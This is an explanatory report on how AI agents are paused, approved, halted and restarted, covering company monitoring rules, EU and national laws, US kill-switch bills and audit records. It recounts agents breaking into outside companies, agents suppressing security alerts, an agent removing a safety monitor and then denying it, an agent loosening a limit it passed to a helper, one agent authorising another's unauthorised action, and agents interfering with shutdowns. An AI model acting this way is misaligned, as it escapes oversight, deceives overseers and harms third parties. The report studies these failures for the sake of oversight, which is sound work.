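OpenAI took another nine days to shut down every copy of the model. It blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version that staff had found since the 23 July report.

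Other developers have also been slow to notice break-ins by their models. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations only when staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google reported in September 2026, after a newspaper's inquiry, that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that four of its models had reached outside systems in test sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Sessions that long give staff plenty of time to halt an agent, but only if someone knows there is a reason to.

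### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors now examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

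The rule covers only the most severe alerts. Even for those, the monitors aim to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the work. An hour of wrong refunds at one a second would cost the retailer $540,000. OpenAI is working on software that stops a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut work down automatically.

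The three paged teams may also disagree, since the research team presumably wants its experiment finished. A company that copies the rule should let any one team pause the work, even if the others object.

OpenAI's technical report also commits the company to clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve "restoration". The company would then assign the right to restart separately from the right to halt. The report does not assign each decision to a particular job.

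OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the result is limited evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

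For less severe problems, OpenAI often lets the person using an agent resume it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal monitor that pauses a long session and alerts the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. Customers who use Astra, a more capable model, through ChatGPT or the coding agent may get a similar choice, but a task that reaches the model through a developer's own software stops. A programmer may be well placed to judge whether an alarm about their own files is false, but at the retailer, the same arrangement would let the clerk restart a payment run that a monitor had paused.

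### Instructions that agents read as permission

During the July incident, one agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was probably unauthorized, and it paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. In a different exchange, an agent asked the others to consent to or veto an email to the owner of some data, and one refused. As with the retailer's payments, an agent can usefully refuse an action but not approve one.

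On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents read their own users' instructions too broadly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent suppressed automatic security alerts on 3 October. On 6 October another agent removed a safety monitor and later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI said both agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" these safeguards.

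In the first case, a researcher had told the agent not to post in Slack, a workplace chat service, while it collected material there. Help Net Security reports that the agent at first decided this didn't cover safety alerts, then changed its mind. In the second, the user had asked the agent to copy an arrangement from existing code. The agent had also been told never to disable the monitor, but it weakened this to "as appropriate" when it passed the job to a helper. The agent and the helper then both read the phrase as permission to drop the monitor.

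An instruction that doesn't mention alerts or monitors is not approval to switch them off. For example, the retailer's finance manager might tell the agent to stop messaging staff for the evening because she is in a meeting. If the agent then suppressed the warning about three refunds to one account, it would be acting without her approval. The clerk couldn't approve this either, even with an explicit instruction, because the clerk has no right to loosen the rules.

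The second case also shows that limits can change when agents pass them to their helpers in their own words. The harness should attach the original rule to every helper and enforce it in code.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It is testing whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid being monitored. The answer matters for training, but either way the monitor has to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI has specifically told its reviewer agent to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require evidence that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to end work without it. This should help with a related gap, in which monitored agents started new work that was not monitored.

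Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic control stopped either run. That threshold looks too high, because an agent that disables a monitor can prevent every later alert. An attempt to disable one should be enough to pause the agent.

### What the safety frameworks cover

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more capable and mostly work like approval gates for whole models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further protections.

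Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a similar commitment to pause training if models became too capable for the company to control. Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company can still withhold a model. It decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in the model's capabilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

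These commitments depend on a model's capabilities, but developers usually halt a model because of something it has done. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra under its framework, although it says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and staff halted it only after a security alert.

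In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators inside AI companies and coordinated checkpoints on capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez also argues that such proposals address the pace of development but leave open the conditions for stopping a system already in operation. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly sets such conditions for its own research, although the rule is part of the company's monitoring and incident procedures. OpenAI says it will revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release.

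OpenAI now also requires Astra and similar models to go through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before its own staff can use them.

### Developers that paused their own work

Developers have halted their own training, testing and releases several times since mid-2026. The companies made these decisions themselves, except for the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5, which followed a US government order.

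| What stopped | Why | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model | It took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't covered | New tests, further training and a monitor that can pause sessions |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, early July | Agents compromised and crashed a shared service | Repairs to the known weaknesses |
| Some OpenAI training, including Astra's, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
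| OpenAI's largest planned training run, until 28 August | The same concerns | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Claude's unauthorized actions during tests | New safeguards |
| Anthropic's early training of its next model, until at least January 2027 | No incident | Progress on safety that satisfies the company |

OpenAI was careful when it restarted its long-running model. It first replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access. The replays tested both the model and the safeguards, although a model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay, and replays of old failures reveal little about new ones. OpenAI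 had no comparable evidence when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability and halted some "internal activities" involving the model, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident it had also paused research work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each workload before letting it resume, and many involving Astra were still waiting on 18 August. A similar staged return would suit the retailer's agent.

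On 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run two days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and the company had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls during the pause. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

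The company that wants to use the model also decides whether it is safe to resume. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. The leadership has to weigh the group's advice against the drawbacks of waiting. Anthropic warns investors in its share-offering filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The retailer avoids this conflict by having a head of risk who doesn't answer its customers decide on restarts, but a developer's chief executive is responsible for both safety and sales.

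Staff can still prompt a halt. KTVU reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers voiced safety concerns. This resembles the refinery worker's right to recommend a shutdown, though one reported case doesn't show that such concerns usually lead to a halt.

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because its models took unauthorized actions during tests. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

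On 30 November Amodei announced further measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic doesn't intend to stop development altogether, but the decision remains its own, and Amodei wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

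Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure. Like the retailer's one-hour hold on refunds, the wait is useful only if someone examines the model in that time and has the right to extend the wait.

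OpenAI's experience suggests roughly how long that examination might take. The first message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages about two weeks later. The company didn't connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, 69 days after the first message. Those agents were in training and testing, so the comparison is loose. Still, a company could need more than 14 days to understand a problem that one of its teams has already noticed.

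### What outside assessors may see and publish

After the July incident, OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days in total. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, which had already passed, so they could explain the agents' behaviour but not interrupt it.

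Assessors now have more continuous access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In its first findings under this arrangement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which affects how much time the company's safety staff have to test each one. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, who may publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

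An assessor who has only the rights to see and publish may not halt an agent. If such an assessor saw what OpenAI's team saw in late May, they would have to persuade someone at the company to act. Being on the premises would help, because the assessor could raise the matter that day without waiting to publish a report.

A developer could also let assessors pause tests but reserve for itself the right to restart them. Pausing a hacking test by mistake would do little harm compared with a break-in at another company. Large training runs are harder because a pause could idle a lot of expensive equipment. The developer could instead require a senior safety officer to answer an assessor's request to halt a run within 30 minutes and to record the reason for any refusal.

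## What the law requires and when outsiders may order a halt

The assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't halt anything, because their rights come from agreements with the companies. Legislators could give outsiders stronger rights, and a few have. The European Union requires that people be able to halt certain AI systems, but gives that right mainly to the organisations using them.

### The stop function in the EU AI Act

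Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. The Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If the retailer bought an agent to screen job applicants, the agent's maker would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer.

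Article 14 sets out the provider's oversight duties. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or reverse its output. The provider can build these measures into the system or tell the deployer what to set up, and the measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as amended in July 2026.

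The Act doesn't define a safe state, as Perez notes. For the screening agent, it should at least mean that no more rejection emails go out, including any the agent had already scheduled.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to stop the system probably lacks the necessary authority. Under paragraph 5, if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, such as a risk to people's safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

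Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks. The retailer could notice that the agent rejects nearly every applicant over 50, but it couldn't inspect the model to find out why. Suspension also covers only the retailer's own use, so the same agent could keep rejecting applicants at other companies.

### Where the Act requires approval

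Articles 14 and 26 require someone's approval only for certain biometric systems. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so the rule doesn't require full separation of duties. It doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match in those settings can lead to an arrest.

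Article 26(10) covers investigators who use such a system after the event to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review, to authorise the use beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the investigators must stop using the system immediately and delete the data. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

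| Provision | Who holds the right or duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(d) | The overseer | The ability to disregard, override or reverse an output |
| Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer | The ability to halt the system |
| Article 14(5) | Two competent people | Approval of a biometric match before anyone acts on it |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Suspension of use when there are signs of a risk |
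| Article 26(10) | A judge or administrative authority | Approval of a police search, before it or within 48 hours |

An investigator can run the search first and ask for authorization as late as the 47th hour, so the last row is only partly a case of pre-authorization. It is still unusual because an outsider's refusal ends that use of the system.

Under these two articles, the screening agent could reject 500 applicants without anyone approving the rejections, provided a competent overseer could halt it. Other laws may be stricter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the data-protection rule on automated decisions among those that recruitment agents trigger.

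### When the rules apply, and to which agents

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly beforehand. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

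Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension. Systems already in use on the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A screening agent first used in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years.

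The AI Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Under their classification, agents that issue refunds or pay invoices are not normally high-risk. The retailer would have to tell EU customers that they are dealing with an AI system and follow data-protection law, but the Act would not require a stop button or a trained overseer.

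The agent would become high-risk if it also judged customers' creditworthiness, for example to offer them instalment plans. The size of a payment makes no difference. The high-risk rules cover an agent that ranks applicants for a weekend job in a shop, but not one that sends $200,000 to a supplier. This is reasonable for a law that protects people's safety and rights, since the retailer already has its own reasons to guard its money. But many of the agents that can move money or delete records will have only the controls their owners choose.

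High-risk agents may have difficulty complying with the Act even after 2027. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. An overseer who learned a system's limits in January may be wrong about them by June, and may not recognise when to halt it.

### No public authority holds the button

The Act gives the overseer a stop button, and Perez finds that no public authority has the power to press it or order its use. Authorities have slower powers over whether a system may be on the market. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, and may allow up to 15 working days. The authority must impose its own restrictions only if the company doesn't take adequate action. A recall can include disabling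 a system already in use, but a faulty screening agent could reject applicants for three weeks before that happened.

The authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and against one whose paperwork is missing. An applicant who suspects the screening agent of discrimination may complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

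The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, which many agents run on. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office can now also carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These powers could put a company under heavy pressure, but they are designed for investigations that last weeks or months.

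The duty to act can also fall on a company that is less able to halt the system. If the retailer put its own name on the screening agent and offered it to other shops, it would normally become the provider under the law. The original developer would still run the model but would owe the retailer only information, technical access and other help with compliance. Perez notes that the Act directs this help at certifying the system and does not mention stopping it. The retailer should therefore make sure its contract with the developer includes a right to an immediate halt.

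### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, two laws in Korea, two sets of rules in China, and one law each in Vietnam and California. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a halt across several companies, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume.

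The law requires more than the figure of seven in forty suggests. The forty include nine technical standards and company frameworks, which aren't legislation, and thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. The survey also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so it presumably omits the EU rule requiring trading firms to have a kill function, one of the most detailed halting rules in force.

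Only three of the seven laws, those of the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use a system. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a company that learns a customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

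China's rules mainly concern content. Since 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. Rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, go a little further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez treats this record-keeping duty as the only provision in any of these laws that even partly answers what to preserve.

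### Korea and Vietnam

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company that develops, uses or provides an intelligent information service to activate an emergency shutdown, but only if people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

But the law doesn't require companies to build an emergency shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend one, so an official could order a company to use a function it never built. No single agency is in charge, and Perez doubts that a power spread across agencies could meet a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a clause about funding research.

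Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. When necessary, the authority can also order a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act.

Vietnam's authority can ordinarily order a halt only after a serious incident, whereas Korea's can order one to prevent an incident. Vietnam makes an exception for systems that were already running when its law took effect. These have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the authority can order a system suspended if it finds a risk of serious harm. This power ends with the compliance period, though the systems may be no safer by then.

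Neither country's power is likely to affect the retailer's refunds. Wrong refunds don't threaten anyone's life, so a Korean agency would have no grounds for an emergency shutdown. The powers would matter more if an agent ran a chemical plant or gave medical advice.

### American reporting rules, bills and orders

No US federal law lets an official order a running AI system to halt. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that nothing in the section creating this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, the president and six companies recommended several layers of controls and audits, but the accord does not mention halting a system.

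State law mostly requires developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act has the same wording and takes effect in January 2027. If such an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. As Perez points out, neither statute specifies what the authority should then do or ensures that it has the power to intervene.

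The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create a power for outsiders to order a halt. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, are offered to outside users and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The company would have to keep the ability to block users, reduce the system's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down.

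The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, even if this causes no damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out, because officials would have no access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, and officials could inspect its compliance.

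Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fine for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. A company at the threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could hardly afford to ignore an order. It could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

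The AI Emergency Button Act is more modest. Its sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, says it would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul blocked the request, as any single senator can, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared a broad mandate would reach ordinary products such as software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

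House members introduced two related bills the same month. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes another AI Emergency Button Act, from Tom Kean Jr, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the national standards institute write guidelines for controlling agents. Those guidelines could help a company like the retailer more directly than a kill switch for frontier models, because the retailer's agent is far below the thresholds in Lieu's bill.

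California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms and for independent experts to keep verifying that they work. According to Financial Express, his office named four advisers five days later. The order doesn't require any company to install a mechanism. A law that did could be vetoed, as California's SB 1047 was in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every copy they controlled.

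Continuing verification is the most useful part of the California plan. A study described by Financial Express tested whether AI agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs. The researchers created these situations deliberately, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. But they suggest that a shutdown mechanism that works on a single agent needs to be tested again when agents work together.

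Lieu's bill contains a halting power that can be compared with those in force, but Congress had not enacted the bill when Perez finished the survey in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Who can order a halt | What triggers it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The national market authority, by withdrawal or recall | An evaluation that finds a risk | The company responsible, within 15 working days at most |
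| Korea's informatization law | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The developer, provider or user |
| Vietnam's AI law | The competent state agency | A serious incident | The developer or provider |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The secretary of homeland security | A covered incident | The company that operates the model |

### The 19 days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government's use of export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may obtain, led to the withdrawal of an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies received the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

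On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so the only way it could comply was to withdraw the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

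Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, and the government validated it. Access then returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The process was much like the aircraft groundings described earlier. In Perez's view, existing halting rules almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based return. But Anthropic and the officials had to work out the conditions while customers waited, and no law would have limited the wait if they had disagreed.

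In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. That request rested only on voluntary agreements, so within weeks the government had obtained a withdrawal and a delay without any law written for either purpose.

### What a supplier's halt does to its customers

If the retailer's agent had run on Fable 5, the harness would have kept running after the withdrawal but received no more answers from the model. A refund already with the payment processor would have gone through, possibly without a note in the order records. Over the 19 days, 19,000 refunds worth $2.85 million would have fallen due, along with 95 supplier payments worth $19 million.

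The supplier payments would be easier to handle, despite their size, because the finance manager could make five bank transfers a day by hand. If each refund takes five minutes by hand, 1,000 refunds a day would take more than 83 hours, the work of at least ten people. The retailer therefore needs a backup mainly for its small payments.

ITPro quotes security executives who advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model, avoid relying on one provider, and prepare a fallback for the most important work. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. For the retailer, the fallback could be a second provider's model that staff have tested on old refund claims. It should be ready in advance, because a company that changes models in a hurry is likely to skip the tests.

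An automatic backup can undo a company's own decision to halt an agent. Suppose the operations supervisor halts a faulty agent by cutting its link to the model. If the harness treats the lost connection as an outage and switches to the backup model, the agent resumes issuing refunds within seconds, without the head of risk's consent. The harness should check the halt record before it switches, and the backup model should have the same limits and approval gates as the first.

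After the supplier resumes a model, the customer still has to decide whether to use it again. Fable 5 came back with an extra filter, so it might have refused or diverted some requests it had previously answered. The head of risk should treat the returning model as a new version and let it issue a limited number of refunds before it takes over from the backup.

Organisations can't rely on suppliers to halt a faulty agent, because a model provider usually can't tell, for example, that a refund has gone to the wrong customer. Yet ITPro reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

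A supplier's halt could be dangerous for hospitals, banks and water companies. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a minimum service going during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Existing continuity rules and AI laws do not impose this duty. Without a minimum service, officials may hesitate to halt a dangerous model because the halt could hurt people.

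### Whether a government should be able to order a halt

Lieu justifies a government power to order a halt by arguing that AI systems now carry out financial transactions and control machinery, while their developers have no legal obligation to keep a means of shutting them down. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's hacking incident as reasons for the bill. Perez adds that the developer usually knows most about a model's dangers but loses money and reputation if the model stops. An official doesn't have that conflict, but may have political ones.

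Courts can already order some halts under general law. In the incidents Perez coded, judges were responsible for 41 of the 241 stops, 28 of them on public-law grounds. An Italian court held in 2020 that a delivery company's algorithm for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change. Litigation is too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into computers, though it works for harms that continue for months.

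Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes the main case against the bill in Reason. He thinks officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to solve a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly supports Thierer's point about speed. During the nine days OpenAI took to trace the intrusion to its own agents, no official could have known which company to order to stop. An order might have helped in the next nine days, before OpenAI had shut down every copy of the model. Even then, Lieu's bill might not have applied, because it covers technology that a company sells to outside users and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype. A duty to report unexplained agent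 activity promptly would probably have helped more than a kill switch.

The worry about a false baseline seems less convincing for an emergency power. It makes sense for safety tests, where a company might run the required ten tests and skip an eleventh. But the bill would mostly require a company to be able to shut its system down and to do so when ordered, which wouldn't give it much reason to cut back on other precautions.

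Misuse is the strongest objection to the kill-switch bill. In the Fable 5 case, for example, the government published neither its evidence nor its legal basis for halting a product that many companies used. But it did this without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill wouldn't prevent a repeat. A statute could at least require the government to give reasons and allow a prompt appeal.

A power that is too broad could also do more harm than the system it halts. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if officials use it too aggressively or without clear standards. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, doubts that a shutdown could be complete, because AI runs on phones, laptops and networks and someone would first have to find it all. Her objection applies most to models that people can download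 and less to those that run only on their developer's servers, as Anthropic's quick withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

Perez proposes a narrower emergency power. It would also cover companies that host models, supply computing or carry agents' requests to their tools, so that an official could block one dangerous activity without shutting down a whole model. Each order would have to state its reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also list the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them.

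Lieu's bill includes proportionality and an appeal, but no expiry date or conditions for resuming. A company could repair the fault and still have no agreed way to show that the order should end. If the June directive had met Perez's conditions, it could have stated on the first day that Fable 5 might return once a filter blocked the known bypass, and named the agency that would test the filter. Anthropic might still have needed 19 days to build the filter, but its customers would have known what had to happen before Fable 5 could return.

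## How approvals, halts and restarts are audited

Suppose an auditor visits the retailer in July and asks how well its staff controlled the agent in June. The finance manager can show 150 decisions on supplier payments, each with a name and a time. The operations supervisor halted nothing in June and has no record to show, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent behaved well or nobody was watching it.

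The finance manager's records are also weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that someone with her login clicked "approve" 150 times. People in the experiments described earlier often approved dangerous requests, so the auditor needs to know whether she would have refused a bad one. Only tests can show that for her or the supervisor, but the retailer can at least make the supervisor's work easier to see.

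### Recording the decision not to halt

Every alert should end in a recorded decision. If refunds run 30% above normal one Monday, the supervisor might find that customers are returning goods from a weekend sale, and let the agent carry on. The software can require, before closing the alert, a short entry with the decision, the reason and what the supervisor checked. An auditor can later reopen a few of these entries and check whether the reasons were sound.

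According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test didn't need to be stopped. Because this advice was recorded, outsiders can ask what the staff knew when they gave it.

These entries cover only problems that set off an alert, and a tired supervisor may type "looks fine" 20 times without really checking. The company has to stage a fault that no alert catches to find out whether anyone would notice it.

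### What to record

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running large numbers of agents, separates logs from audit records. A log is whatever the software writes out, while an audit record comes with rules on how long to keep it, who may read it and how to protect it from changes. Its approval records contain the approver's identity and authority, the information they saw, the decision, the time and any modifications. AWS also asks for the reason. The security organisation OWASP asks for the action's parameters, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). For a supplier payment, those are the payee, account, amount and invoice.

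The information on the approver's screen is easy to leave out of the record and hard to reconstruct later. If a fraudster had already altered the supplier records, the screen would have shown two matching account numbers, and the finance manager's approval would have been reasonable. The retailer would then need to protect its supplier records, and retraining the manager would not help.

The table applies the same approach to the retailer's other rights.

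| Decision | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | The agent and the person who started it, the approver and their authority, the exact payment, the evidence on screen, the rule in force, the reason, the times of the request and the decision, and the bank's transaction number |
| Decision not to halt | The alert, who looked at it, what they checked, the reason and the time |
| Halt | Who ordered it and why, which agents and credentials it covered, when it took effect, and which payments were in flight |
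| Restart | Who authorized it, what the person who halted the agent reported, the repair, the status of each unfinished payment, the agent's new limits, and the times of the authorization and of the first action |
| Change to a rule | The old and new rules, who proposed and agreed to the change, and when it expires |

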